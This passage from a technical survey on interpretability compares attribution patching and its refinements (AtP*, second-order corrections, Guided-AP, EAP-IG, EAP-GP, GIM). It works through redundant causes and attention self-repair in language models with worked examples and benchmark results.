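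GradDrop helped less on the larger sets of prompts. Whether a component's effects nearly cancel tends to depend on the exact prompts, so a component that attribution patching misses on one pair usually gets a fair score on others. Attribution patching averages the absolute values of the scores over all pairs, so these other scores raise the component's average. Saturated attention was still a problem across prompts, so the query and key correction remained useful.

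For a single pair of prompts, Kramár and colleagues suggest using AtP* in full. For many prompts, they suggest attribution patching with only the query and key correction for attention components, and plain attribution patching for neurons. They are less confident in their advice for whole layers, where linear estimates are worse and exact patching is often feasible. For more assurance, researchers can also use a diagnostic that patches random subsets of components to bound the size of any missed effect.

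These tests measured how well the methods rank components, and Kramár and colleagues did not report how close the estimated effects were to the true ones. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues measured this for plain attribution patching on Pythia-410M, using prompts about names. The correlation with exact patching was 0.88 for attention outputs, 0.70 for the residual stream and 0.50 for MLP outputs. A method can therefore be useful for narrowing down which components to examine, even if it estimates the size of their effects rather poorly.

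All the 2024 results come from one family of models and a handful of prompt sets. Kramár and colleagues expect them to carry over to other language models but say they can't rule out different behaviour, especially in much larger ones.

### Single effects as the ground truth

The ground truth in all these tests was a component's single effect, meaning the size of the change in loss when that component alone took its corrupted value. This choice suits the method's purpose of approximating activation patching, but it determines what counts as a miss.

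A redundant component therefore belongs at or near the bottom of the true ranking, and zero is the correct score for it. If we treat x1 and x2 in the two-input example as components, plain attribution patching already scores both correctly at (1, 1), so AtP* has no error to correct. A method that gave each of them 1/2, as integrated gradients does, would do worse in these tests because the researcher would then check two components that exact patching shows to have no effect.

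Denoising can reveal such components. Kramár and colleagues tried it briefly with the 120 pairs about names, but AtP* performed notably worse than with noising, and they had no satisfactory explanation.

Kramár and colleagues also acknowledge that when later components change their behaviour to make up for a patched one, patching that component alone has a small effect even if it was mainly responsible for the output in the clean run. They suggest that GradDrop may partly compensate for this backup behaviour, because one of its backward passes leaves out the later component's response. In the four-layer model, a component with a direct effect of 1.00 and a backup response of −1.00 through layer 3 has a total effect of 0 but a GradDrop score of 0.33.

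Nanda noticed something similar in GPT-2 small, where backup heads take over when a head that copies the right name fails. The backup heads respond very nonlinearly, so they can compensate for the missing head in a full patch without doing so in the linear estimate. Nanda therefore expects attribution patching to flag the original head as important despite its backups, and suggests that this inaccuracy is in some ways an advantage. But if a researcher then checks the ranking by exactly patching one component at a time, the head's measured effect is near zero and it drops off the list.

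## Does a more accurate estimate of single patching recover redundant causes?

AtP* computes the softmax exactly but still uses slopes for everything after it. Zhang and Wang correct for those later steps too, by including the curvature of the whole network. This can bring the estimate much closer to the result of activation patching, but it can't recover a redundant cause, because the true effect of patching such a component alone is zero or close to it.

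### Adding curvature to the estimate

To the straight-line estimate of attribution patching, a Taylor expansion adds a term for how the output bends. For a component whose value is a single number:

change in output = slope × patch + ½ × curvature × patch² + remainder

Here the patch is the new value minus the old one, and the curvature is the second derivative, or how fast the slope changes. Attribution patching keeps only the first term, so if the patch is small, most of the error comes from omitting the second term.

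For an activation with many numbers, the curvature is a table with an entry for every pair of them, called the Hessian. For 1,000 numbers the table would have a million entries. Zhang and Wang get the term they need without building it:

1. Calculate the attribution patching estimate, which is a sum of slopes times patches.
2. Differentiate that sum with respect to the activation. The result is the Hessian multiplied by the patch, known as a Hessian-vector product.
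3. Multiply the result by the patch again, halve it, and add it to the estimate.

The correction has to use the curvature of the whole network. In three model families, this curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the patched neuron's activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting with the activation function's curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than making no correction.

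A multi-step version for large patches divides the patch into K equal parts, moves the component one part at a time, and recalculates the slope and curvature at each point. In theory, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/K².

The saturated softmax from the attention example shows why several steps may be necessary. The patch lowers the first position's lead from 8 to 0, which reduces that position's weight from 0.9997 to 0.5.

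| Method | Estimated change in the weight |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching | −0.003 |
| Second-order correction, one step | −0.013 |
| Two steps | −0.21 |
| Five steps | −0.48 |
| Ten steps | −0.497 |
| Exact | −0.4997 |

One step hardly helps because the curvature at a lead of 8 is as tiny as the slope. Only the later steps reach the part of the curve where the weight changes.

The one-step correction can also make the estimate worse. If the lead falls from 1 to −7, the weight drops by 0.73. Attribution patching gives an estimated drop of 1.57, the one-step correction gives 4.48, and five steps give 0.77.

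A simpler way to remove the second-order error is to measure the slope halfway through the patch. If the slope changes at a constant rate, its midpoint value equals its average, so multiplying it by the patch gives the exact change. *Whose Effect Is It?* proves that using the midpoint slope leaves only a third-order error. In the softmax example, the midpoint slope predicts a change of −0.14, which is closer than the one-step correction but still far from −0.50.

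The same paper tested midpoint slopes in thirteen models at the last internal state before the output, where the exact effect is known. The median error was between 0.05% and 3.8%, depending on the model. This state is an easy place for a linear estimate because only a final normalisation and the output layer follow it. To find the midpoint slope for one component alone, a researcher has to run the model with that component moved halfway, and an exact patch also takes only one run.

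### How much the errors shrink

Zhang and Wang compared their estimates with exact patching on the five components with the largest true effects, and divided the average error by the range of true effects. The table shows their results for attention heads on two tasks: completing a sentence with the right name (indirect-object identification) and recalling a fact.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps |
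|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% |

On Pythia-410M, the patches were too large for a single expansion, and the error more than doubled with one step. Five steps corrected this but were only slightly more accurate than attribution patching. On factual recall, the error was still nearly half the range with five steps.

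These leftover errors are puzzling because, with enough steps, the correction should converge on the exact effect, and so should integrated gradients along the path of a single head. Yet on Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang report an error of 17.26% for integrated gradients with 10 steps and 18.47% with 35. Taking too few steps is therefore unlikely to be the whole problem. The 10-step result also weakens their claim that five steps of their method beat 35 steps of integrated gradients with less than a third of the compute, because 10 steps of integrated gradients use the same compute as their method and did about as well.

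Zhang and Wang identify estimates that need correcting with a reliability score, which is the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first-order estimate. A score near 1 means that curvature could change the result by as much as the estimate itself. In a test on 3,600 estimates from Pythia-410M, they flagged scores above 0.3. This flagged about 40% of the estimates and caught 89% of those with errors of more than 50%, but only 36% of the flagged estimates had errors that large.

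That is a reasonable trade-off for a first filter. But the score requires the same Hessian-vector product as the one-step correction, so calculating the score also gives the correction. The score saves work only if the flagged components are then passed to a method that takes more compute, such as a multi-step correction or an exact patch.

The softmax example gets a score of 4 and is flagged, although the actual error is about 185 times the estimate. On an exactly flat plateau, the first-order estimate is zero. Zhang and Wang flag the component by convention, but the one-step correction adds nothing. For Suzy's lone throw at (2, 0), one step leaves the estimate at 0, while five steps give 0.8, close to the true single effect of 1.

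Attention head L4H11 in GPT-2 (head 11 of layer 4, counting from zero) detects repeated words. On the name task, its true effect was 0.765, the seventh largest of 144. Attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th, and the reliability score of 1.32 flagged the head. It is a good example of what the method can fix, because patching it alone has a large effect that the gradient understated.

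The main comparison leaves out AtP\*, on the grounds that it scores components at a different level of detail. An appendix tests a reimplementation on Pythia-410M, where the error for attention heads was 4.4% with attribution patching, 2.9% with AtP\* and 1.0% with one second-order step. These results are little evidence about the original method, because the patches replaced the heads' outputs, which come after the softmax that AtP\* recomputes, and because the appendix describes GradDrop differently from how Kramár and colleagues do.

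### Replacing some estimates with exact measurements

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, do without second derivatives. Their method, Guided-AP, patches a few components exactly and uses the errors this reveals to correct the others. For one prompt and one layer, it works as follows:

1. Estimate the effect of every neuron by attribution patching.
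2. Sort the neurons by the size of their estimates, divide them into eight equal groups, and patch eight from each group exactly.
3. Take the median of these 64 errors and add it to every estimate that remains unmeasured.
4. Patch another 192 neurons exactly, choosing those with the largest estimates.

The shared correction helps when most errors on a prompt have the same sign. On three tasks in Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, Guided-AP's average error was 17% to 26% lower than that of using the same time to compute exact patches for the largest estimates.

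The comparison with other methods on the name task is more informative. Its error measure is the sum of all errors divided by the sum of all true effects.

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Exact patches of the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| Second-order correction of 256 neurons, five steps | 1.31% | 169 |
| Integrated gradients for 256 neurons, eight steps | 1.31% | 147 |
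| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Exact patches of all 14,336 neurons | 0% | 125 |

Using derivatives to correct the estimates for 256 neurons took longer than patching every neuron in the layer exactly. In a separate timing on Qwen3-8B, one Hessian-vector product took as long as about 15 exact patches. These figures depend on the implementation, since exact patches are easy to run in batches. But they suggest that a researcher who wants accurate single effects for a short list of components should usually measure them by exact patching.

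Zhang, Zheng and Wang also applied Guided-AP across prompts. They took 1,600 exact measurements on 50 prompts, averaged the errors for each attention head, and used these averages to correct the heads' estimated average effects on new prompts. This reduced the error by 75% to 79% on factual completion. But it increased the error by 52% for Qwen2.5-7B on the name task, probably because the method had sampled heads with large estimates, whose errors were not typical.

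A more accurate estimate of single patching does not recover redundant causes. On a single prompt, a redundant neuron gets the same correction as a neuron with no role, so the correction can't distinguish the two. Across prompts, the method learns the difference between the estimate and the exact single effect. For x1 in the two-input example, both are 0, so there is no error to learn. The paper states that it estimates isolated effects, and that low error does not imply that a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour when many components change together.

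### Redundancy and mixed derivatives

All these methods estimate the single effect. In the two-input example at (1, 1), the multi-step correction measures zero slope and curvature at every step as x1 goes from 1 to 0, so it correctly returns 0 for x1 however many steps it takes.

A smoother function shows what the calculation leaves out:

f(x1, x2) = x1 + x2 − x1 × x2

At (1, 1) the output is 1. Removing either input alone leaves it at 1, and removing both lowers it to 0, as with the two stones. The slope with respect to x1 is 1 − x2, which is 0 here. The curvature with respect to x1 alone is also 0, because the slope doesn't depend on x1.

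It does depend on x2. If x2 falls from 1 to 0, the slope for x1 rises from 0 to 1, so x1 starts to matter once x2 is gone. The mixed second derivative measures this dependence, and here it equals −1. When both inputs change by −1, the second-order expansion is:

change in output = 0 (slopes) + 0 (each input's own curvature) + (−1) × (−1) × (−1) = −1

This is the exact joint effect, and all of it comes from the mixed term. Zhang and Wang's correction for a single component includes only that component's own curvature. They acknowledge this and note that the missing terms affect results for whole circuits but not the ranking of components by their single effects. Their error guarantee for a set of components also applies to the sum of the single effects. In this example, their method would correctly estimate that sum as 0, but the joint effect is 1.

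The sign of the mixed derivative matters as much as its size:

| Function at (1, 1) | Slopes | Own curvatures | Mixed derivative | Single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 − x1 × x2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| x1 × x2 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| min(1, x1 + x2) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 1 |

In the middle row, both inputs are necessary, and the mixed derivative is just as large but positive. In the bottom row, the mixed derivative is zero even though the inputs are redundant. The plateau is flat around (1, 1), so derivatives of every order are zero there, and no expansion at that point can capture the drop to 0.

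The joint effect exceeds the sum of the single effects by an amount that depends on the mixed derivative at all values between (0, 0) and (1, 1), not just at the present activations. For min(1, x1 + x2), the entire excess comes from the line x1 + x2 = 1, where the slopes suddenly change. Real networks are usually smoother, but they can have nearly the same problem. In Mueller's example of two neurons near the upper plateau of a logistic function, the interaction accounts for 0.95 of the drop in output when both are removed, but the mixed term at the present activations predicts 0.0004.

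Mixed derivatives are substantial in language models, though. Zhang, Zheng and Wang measured them for attention heads in Qwen3-8B on the name task. For each head, they took the square root of the sum of its squared mixed derivatives with all the other heads, then divided by the head's own curvature. The median ratio rose from 5.8 among 32 heads to 77.2 among 1,152. Much of this increase comes from the growing number of pairs, since a typical mixed derivative is only about one to two times as large as the head's own curvature. Squaring removes the signs, so the ratio shows that heads interact but not whether they are redundant.

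According to Zhang and Wang, measuring all mixed terms requires a number of Hessian-vector products that grows with the square of the number of components. But a single product can return one component's mixed terms with all the others, so one product per component may be enough. The plateau would still be an obstacle.

Their appendix on compute requirements describes a shortcut that patches all components in a single Hessian-vector product and then splits the result between them, which may bring in mixed terms by accident. In the smooth example above, this would give each input a change of −½ instead of 0. That is wrong as an estimate of the single effect, but it would credit both redundant causes with the same half each that they receive from integrated gradients.

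### Patching only part of a component

If patching a whole component does nothing, a researcher can still patch part of it by searching for the direction (a weighted combination of the activation's numbers) whose replacement changes the output most. *Whose Effect Is It?* shows why the result can be misleading.

Suppose an activation has two numbers and changes by (1, 0) between the two prompts, and an attention score depends only on the second number. Patching the whole activation leaves the score unchanged. But if we patch only along the diagonal, the activation changes by (½, ½), and the score changes because the second number has increased by ½. The part of the change we left out, (½, −½), would have cancelled that increase.

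This can matter a lot for small attention weights. Suppose a head gives a position a weight of 0.000335, so the score must rise by about 8 before the weight becomes large. If the score doesn't depend on anything that differs between the prompts, patching the whole activation at that position has no effect through this head. Patching one direction can still raise the score by up to half the product of the length of the activation's change and the length of the score's gradient. If that product is 20, the score can rise by 10, which increases the weight to 0.88.

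The paper searched for such directions at 18,221 locations in six models of up to a billion parameters. At 4,300 of them, the learned direction had a positive effect but patching the whole activation had no significant positive effect. The effects were mostly small, with a median of 4% of the effect of switching the whole input. Since patching in the activation that the other prompt actually produces doesn't have this effect, a direction found this way is poor evidence of a hidden redundant cause.

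Patching two locations together is a better test for redundant causes. *Whose Effect Is It?* measured what each location added when patched along with one other region of the sentence in the same layer. This would reveal a location whose effect was missed by single patching because the other region was enough to produce the same result. Where the reference effect came from such a pair, it exceeded the location's effect alone by a median of only 0.2% of the effect of switching the whole input. With so many locations, the median could be this small even if a few pairs were strongly redundant, and the test would miss redundancy between layers or among three or more regions.

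### Moving every component at once

Integrated gradients assign attribution to redundant inputs only when the inputs change together along the path, and the same holds for components inside a network. Integrating along the path of one attention head at a time therefore measures only the effect of changing that head alone. It is also slow, because 10 steps for each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B require 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate that this takes about 25 GPU-days per task.

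EAP-IG, which Hanna and colleagues proposed in 2024, moves the whole input gradually from one prompt to the other over several runs. It builds on edge attribution patching (EAP), which scores each connection between two components. EAP multiplies the difference in the sending component's output between the two prompts by the slope of the model's output with respect to the receiving component's input. EAP-IG uses the same difference but averages the slope over the runs. The number of runs doesn't depend on the number of connections.

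Suppose two components, A and B, each copy an input x, and the output is min(1, A + B). As x moves from 1 to 0, both components fall with it. The output's slope with respect to each component is 0 while x is above ½ and 1 below it, so the average slope is ½ and each connection receives an attribution of ½. Averaging over five steps, at x = 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, gives each connection 0.4.

Zhang and Wang object that EAP-IG mixes a component's own effect with its interactions with other components. This is a fair criticism if the aim is to estimate single effects. But this mixing is why the method works for redundant causes, since their importance lies almost entirely in their interactions. The scores share the weaknesses of integrated gradients for inputs, so each component in a large redundant group will get little credit.

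EAP-IG's scores may also fail to add up to the total change in output, because it gives every step equal weight, while a component inside the network doesn't usually change at a steady rate as the input does. Suppose A equals x² and the output is min(1, 2 × A). As x moves from 1 to 0, the slope of the output with respect to A is 2 for the last 71% of the way, so A scores 1.41, although removing it lowers the output by only 1. This matters little for ranking components if all their scores are distorted alike, but that isn't guaranteed.

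Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, object to the straight path itself. For one connection in the name task, they found that the slope was close to zero along the first and last fifths of the path, so those steps added little information. Their method, EAP-GP, chooses the path as it goes:

1. Start from the clean values and measure the squared distance between the model's current output and its output for the corrupted prompt.
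2. Find the direction of change that reduces this distance fastest.
3. Take a step of fixed length in that direction, and repeat.
4. Average the slopes at the points visited, and multiply by the difference between the clean and corrupted values.

In tests on six datasets with three sizes of GPT-2, EAP-GP found circuits that were up to 17.7% more faithful than circuits of the same size found by earlier gradient-based methods. Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. EAP-GP's precision and recall, measured against circuits that researchers had worked out by hand, were similar to or better than those of the earlier methods.

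A fixed step length keeps the path moving across a nearly flat plateau but fails on an exactly flat one. At (1, 1) in the two-input example, no small change brings the output closer to 0, so there is no direction to choose, and the formula divides zero by zero. The averaging in step 4 can also give too much credit once the path has left the plateau. If the slope were 1 at every point visited, each input would receive a credit of 1, for a total of 2.

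Whether EAP-GP credits redundant components also depends on which activations change along the path. Zhang, Dong and colleagues describe a path that starts from the input, and such a path would change redundant components together. But their formulas replace one activation and keep all the others at their clean values. Taken literally, the formulas would change only one component, and a redundant partner would maintain the output along the whole path.

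EAP-GP's higher faithfulness doesn't show that it finds both of two redundant components, because a circuit needs only one of them to reproduce the behaviour. The improvement may mean that EAP-GP finds at least one of the pair where plain EAP finds neither.

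## What happens when attention holds several copies of the same information?

A text can give the same information at more than one position, and an attention head may draw on several of these positions at once. If a researcher lowers one of the attention scores, the softmax moves the lost weight to other positions, mainly those with the highest remaining scores, because attention weights have to add up to 1. If the values there are similar, the head's output hardly changes. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) call this attention self-repair in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*.

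### Two copies and one copy

Suppose a head attends to three positions with scores of 5, 5 and 0. The value at each of the first two positions adds 1 to the model's output per unit of attention weight, and the value at the third adds nothing. The softmax gives weights of 0.498, 0.498 and 0.003, so the output is 0.997. The reference score for each position is 0.

If we set only the first score to 0, the weights become 0.007, 0.987 and 0.007. The second position gains almost all the weight that the first one lost, so the output falls by only 0.003. If we set both high scores to 0, each position gets a weight of 1/3 and the output falls by 0.33, about 50 times the sum of the two single effects. If we start with both scores at 0, restoring either one brings back nearly all of the 0.33. Edin and colleagues compare this to an example from the philosopher and computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which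 two soldiers in a firing squad shoot a prisoner and either shot alone would have killed him.

Only the scores are redundant here. If we set the value at the first position to 0 and keep the attention weights fixed, the output falls by 0.498, exactly as the gradient predicts. Gradient-based attribution therefore gives a component that supplies the information its share of the credit, but may give none to one that helps the head find it.

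Now suppose there is only one copy, with scores of 5, 0 and 0 and values of 1, 0 and 0. The first attention weight is 0.987. Setting the first score to 0 lowers the output by 0.65, because no other position has the same information. The gradient estimate of this drop is only 0.07, the same failure as with Suzy's lone throw.

### Why the slope vanishes

Write s_k for the attention weight at position k and g_k for the slope of the model's output with respect to that weight. The slope with respect to the score at position j follows in three steps:

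1. When score j rises slightly, its own weight rises at the rate s_j × (1 − s_j), and every other weight falls at the rate s_j × s_k.
2. Multiplying these rates by the slopes and adding them up gives s_j × (1 − s_j) × g_j − Σ s_j × s_k × g_k, where the sum covers the other positions.
3. The weights add up to 1, so 1 − s_j is the sum of the other weights. Substituting this gives:

slope with respect to score j = s_j × Σ s_k × (g_j − g_k), summed over the other positions

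Each term in the sum multiplies another position's weight by the difference between the first position's contribution and that position's. With two copies, the second position has a large weight but contributes the same as the first, so its term is 0. The third position's contribution differs by 1, but its weight is only 0.0034. Multiplying by the first position's weight, 0.498, gives a slope of 0.498 × 0.0034 × 1 = 0.0017. With one copy, both differences are 1, but both of the other weights are tiny.

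In the first case, the attention weight is about ½, where the softmax is steepest, so the weight itself is not on a plateau. Raising the first score increases the output at a rate of 0.250 through its own weight and decreases it at a rate of 0.248 by taking weight from the other copy, so the two effects almost cancel. GradDrop cannot separate them because both pass through the same head.

Edin and colleagues derive a general bound from this. If all positions with weights above some threshold have the same g, the slope for the score of any such position j is at most the threshold times s_j times the sum of the differences between its g and the g of each remaining position.

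Whether a component is redundant also depends on how many scores it changes. For a given query, each key affects one score, so patching the first key in the two-copy example has a true single effect of 0.003. The query affects all the scores. If patching it sends both high scores to 0, its single effect is 0.33, so it is not redundant, although the gradient estimate is just 0.017. AtP\*, which recomputes the softmax, would estimate both single effects correctly.

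### The three changes in GIM

Edin and colleagues propose Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), a method meant to estimate the effect of changing several interacting components together. To score connections, GIM uses EAP's formula but changes how the gradient passes back through three kinds of operation. It needs no more passes through the model than EAP.

GIM first changes the softmax. During the backward pass only, it divides the attention scores by a temperature of 2 and recomputes the weights, which makes them more even. In the two-copy example, the scores become 2.5, 2.5 and 0, and the weights 0.480, 0.480 and 0.039. The third position now has enough weight for its difference from the first to noticeably affect the estimate. The slope is 0.480 × 0.039 = 0.019, which we halve because dividing the scores by 2 halves the effect of each unit of score. Multiplying by the change of 5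 gives an estimate of 0.047.

| Scores set to 0 | Exact effect | Ordinary gradient | Temperature of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two copies | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.047 |
| Both copies | 0.330 | 0.017 | 0.095 |
| The only copy | 0.653 | 0.066 | 0.303 |

(An implementation that left out the last halving would double the figures in the final column.)

The higher temperature brings the estimate for both copies closer to their joint effect, but the estimate is still less than a third of that effect. It makes the estimate for one of the two copies alone much less accurate. It also raises the estimate when there is only one copy and therefore no redundancy. A score that rises with temperature therefore shows that the softmax was masking an effect, but not whether the effect came from a redundant cause or from a sole cause with a saturated weight.

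Raising the temperature further doesn't always help. If one important position has a score of 10 and 1,000 irrelevant ones have scores of 0, setting the important position's score to 0 would lower the output by 0.96. The ordinary estimate of this drop is 0.42, and a temperature of 2 raises it to 0.56. A temperature of 5 reduces it to 0.015, because the irrelevant positions then hold nearly all the weight. Edin and colleagues found that the best temperature varied between models and datasets, and that very high temperatures hurt performance. They chose 2 based on results for one model on two datasets, and say they developed the technique empirically.

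The second change is to treat the scaling factor in normalisation layers as a constant, as RelP does. These layers can also create redundancy. Suppose two components push the activations in the same direction and the layer rescales their sum to a standard length. Removing either one makes the layer amplify the other, so the result stays the same. Fixing the scaling factor gives each component credit for its own contribution.

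The third change halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two quantities that may both depend on the same component. Edin and colleagues give the example of an activation X = 3 that determines a query, 4 × X = 12, and a key, 5 × X = 15. The score is their product, 180, so removing X lowers it by 180. The slope of the score with respect to X is 120, so the gradient estimate of this fall is 3 × 120 = 360, twice the true value. Halving the gradient corrects the estimate to 180. GIM does this where the model multiplies queries by keys, attention weights by values, and the two branches of a gated MLP layer.

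Halving gives the exact answer in this example only because X feeds both factors and goes to 0. If X fell from 3 to 2, the score would fall by 100, but the ordinary estimate would be 120 and the halved estimate 60. If X fed only the query, the ordinary estimate would be right and the halved estimate would be half the true effect. Edin and colleagues acknowledge this second problem, which can arise because a single head or MLP layer may affect queries much more than keys.

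### How common is self-repair?

To find cases in language models, Edin and colleagues looked at the set of attention weights that a head assigns from one position, and applied three criteria:

1. At least one weight in the set must be among the top 1% in importance, measured by the weight times its slope, g.
2. At least two weights must exceed 0.01.
3. The slopes of those weights must be nearly equal, with a standard deviation below a tenth of their mean.

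They found cases in every input, averaging 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. For each case, they compared the joint effect of removing the two largest attention scores to the sum of their separate effects. The joint effect was consistently larger. The temperature change also approximated the joint effect better than the ordinary gradient did, including when they removed three scores at once.

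The criteria select cases where the formula already predicts a slope close to zero, so small separate effects are expected. The more informative findings are that so many cases meet the criteria and that removing both scores changes the model's final output more. Stricter and looser versions of the third criterion gave similar results, although cases that met only the looser version showed less self-repair. The counts are harder to interpret because the total number of sets examined is not given and longer texts offer more chances to find a case. Average text length ranged from 78 tokens in one dataset to 1,184 in another.

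Still, this comes close to simultaneous overdetermination, for which there was no evidence when Mueller wrote. But the redundant causes here are scores within one attention head, not separate neurons or heads.

### Two scores for a circuit

The main test of GIM uses the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), which compares methods for finding circuits. Each method ranks the connections in a model. The benchmark then keeps only the highest-ranked connections and gives the others their values from a second prompt, such as one with a different name. The tasks are completing a sentence with the right name, doing arithmetic, answering simple multiple-choice questions, and answering school science questions.

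The benchmark measures how strongly a model prefers the correct answer to the answer that fits the second prompt. If m is the size of this preference, then:

faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)] / [m(full model) − m(empty circuit)]

A faithfulness of 0 means the circuit does no better than an empty one, and 1 means it matches the full model. Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that push towards the wrong answer.

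Mueller and colleagues calculate faithfulness for circuits containing between 0.1% and 100% of the connections, and summarise the curve in two ways. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. Suppose circuits had a faithfulness of 2 over half the range of sizes and 0 over the other half. Their CPR would be 1, the same as for circuits that matched the model throughout, but their CMD would be 1 instead of 0. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends CPR for finding what makes a model perform well, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on a task, including what harms its performance.

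Edin and colleagues report these averages over eleven combinations of model and task:

| Method | CPR (higher is better) | CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| EAP | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG | 1.56 | 0.07 |
| GIM | 2.13 | 0.07 |

In all eleven combinations, GIM had a higher CPR than EAP-IG, which averages slopes as the whole input changes. The two tied on CMD. The benchmark uses signed attributions to build circuits for CPR but ignores the signs for CMD, so Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM's advantage may come from distinguishing helpful components from harmful ones.

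They also object to CMD because a method that correctly identifies a strongly harmful component will include it in a small circuit, which lowers that circuit's faithfulness. This objection is fair for small circuits, but leaving harmful components out of larger ones can push faithfulness above 1, and a circuit that outperforms the model isn't an accurate account of it either. For someone who wants to know what the network did, matching the model's performance matters as much as performing well.

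*Matryoshka attribution* points out two other weaknesses of CPR. Very high faithfulness at some circuit sizes can offset poor faithfulness at others, and large circuits dominate the score. Circuits with 50% to 100% of the connections account for half of the range of sizes, while those with up to 1% account for only a hundredth of it.

### Does exact patching find better circuits?

If GIM does well because it accounts for interactions, it should be able to outperform even exact measurements of single effects. Edin and colleagues include exact patching of one connection at a time for three of the combinations. Zhang and Wang tested their second-order correction, which estimates the same single effects, on the same benchmark. The table compares the CPR scores.

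| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen2.5-0.5B, names | Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| Exact single patching | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| Second-order correction, five steps | 2.24 | 1.76 | 1.33 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| GIM | 2.24 | 2.02 | 2.47 |

GIM clearly beat exact patching on both Qwen tasks and came just behind it on GPT-2. Taken at face value, this shows that knowing each connection's individual effect exactly isn't enough to build the best circuit, as we would expect if some of the important connections are redundant.

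But the results for exact patching on Qwen look unreliable. An accurate approximation of single effects should produce much the same circuits as exact measurement, yet the second-order correction did considerably better. The gap is even wider on CMD, where exact patching scored 0.49 and the correction 0.02 for the name task on Qwen. Something other than the accuracy of the single effects must account for much of this difference, perhaps the number of prompts or another implementation detail. The correction is probably the fairer comparison for GIM. Zhang and Wang report it for three further combinations, all with Gemma-2-2B, and GIM had the higher CPR in all three.

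Even then, a higher CPR, like EAP-GP's higher faithfulness, doesn't establish that GIM found redundant causes. Better signs alone could raise the score.

GIM is also no longer the strongest method on this benchmark. In late 2025, an ensemble from *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) led by combining gradient-based scores with a learned selection of connections, although GIM had a similar or higher CPR where Edin and colleagues could compare the two. By September 2026, *Matryoshka attribution* led with an average of 5.6 on the benchmark's private test data, against 1.95 for the next entry. It learns a ranking by switching many components partly off at once and adjusting their scores to preserve the model's answer, so it never relies on the effects of single components.

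### Which change does the work?

Edin and colleagues also used GIM to score the words in a prompt. They tested it on seven language models and six datasets, which included film reviews, fact-checking and yes/no questions. The test resembles Miglani and colleagues' removal test, but it replaces words with blanks and gives a separate result for each order of replacement. Comprehensiveness is the average fall in the output, as a fraction of the original output, when the highest-scoring words are replaced first, and should be high. Sufficiency is the same average when the lowest-scoring words are replaced first, and should be low.

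GIM usually did much better than gradient times input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. On film reviews with Llama-3.2 1B, for example, its comprehensiveness was 0.71, compared with 0.34 for gradient times input, 0.28 for integrated gradients and 0.31 for DeepLIFT. AttnLRP came much closer, at 0.69. Over the 30 combinations where both methods were available, GIM had the higher comprehensiveness in 17 and AttnLRP in 9, and they were equal to two decimal places in the other 4. GIM had the better sufficiency in 21 combinations and AttnLRP in 5.

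To find out which of GIM's changes mattered, Edin and colleagues removed them one at a time. Averaging their results over five models and all six datasets gives:

| Version | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Full GIM | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Without the higher temperature | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Without fixed normalisation | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Without halving at products | 0.36 | 0.60 |

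On average, the higher temperature, which is the only change aimed at attention self-repair, made almost no difference to comprehensiveness and a small difference to sufficiency. It helped noticeably in a few cases, such as hate-speech detection with Qwen-2.5 3B, where removing it lowered comprehensiveness from 0.63 to 0.50. It did harm in others, including a fact-checking task with Qwen-2.5 1.5B, where comprehensiveness rose from 0.51 to 0.62 without it. Adding only the higher temperature to the ordinary gradient slightly lowered average comprehensiveness, from 0.38 to 0.37.

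Self-repair can therefore be widespread without explaining much of GIM's success. Most of the gain came from the two simpler changes, which earlier methods had already used separately. However, this study covered only words in the input, because testing circuits takes more computation. Edin and colleagues expect the results to carry over to circuits, since the backward pass is the same. But the temperature change affects queries and keys inside the model, where its contribution could be larger.

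### Worse than plain attribution patching?

In June 2026, Zhang and Wang reported that GIM had a larger error than ordinary attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks, in the same test on attention heads that they used for their own correction.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | GIM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07% | 54.71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78% | 30.56% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.82% | 89.50% |
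| GPT-2, later year | 44.06% | 41.35% |

The exception is the last row, in which the model must name a year later than the one in the prompt. GIM was also worse than attribution patching at identifying the most important heads. For factual recall in Llama-3.1-8B, attribution patching found 46% of the true top five heads and GIM found 24%.

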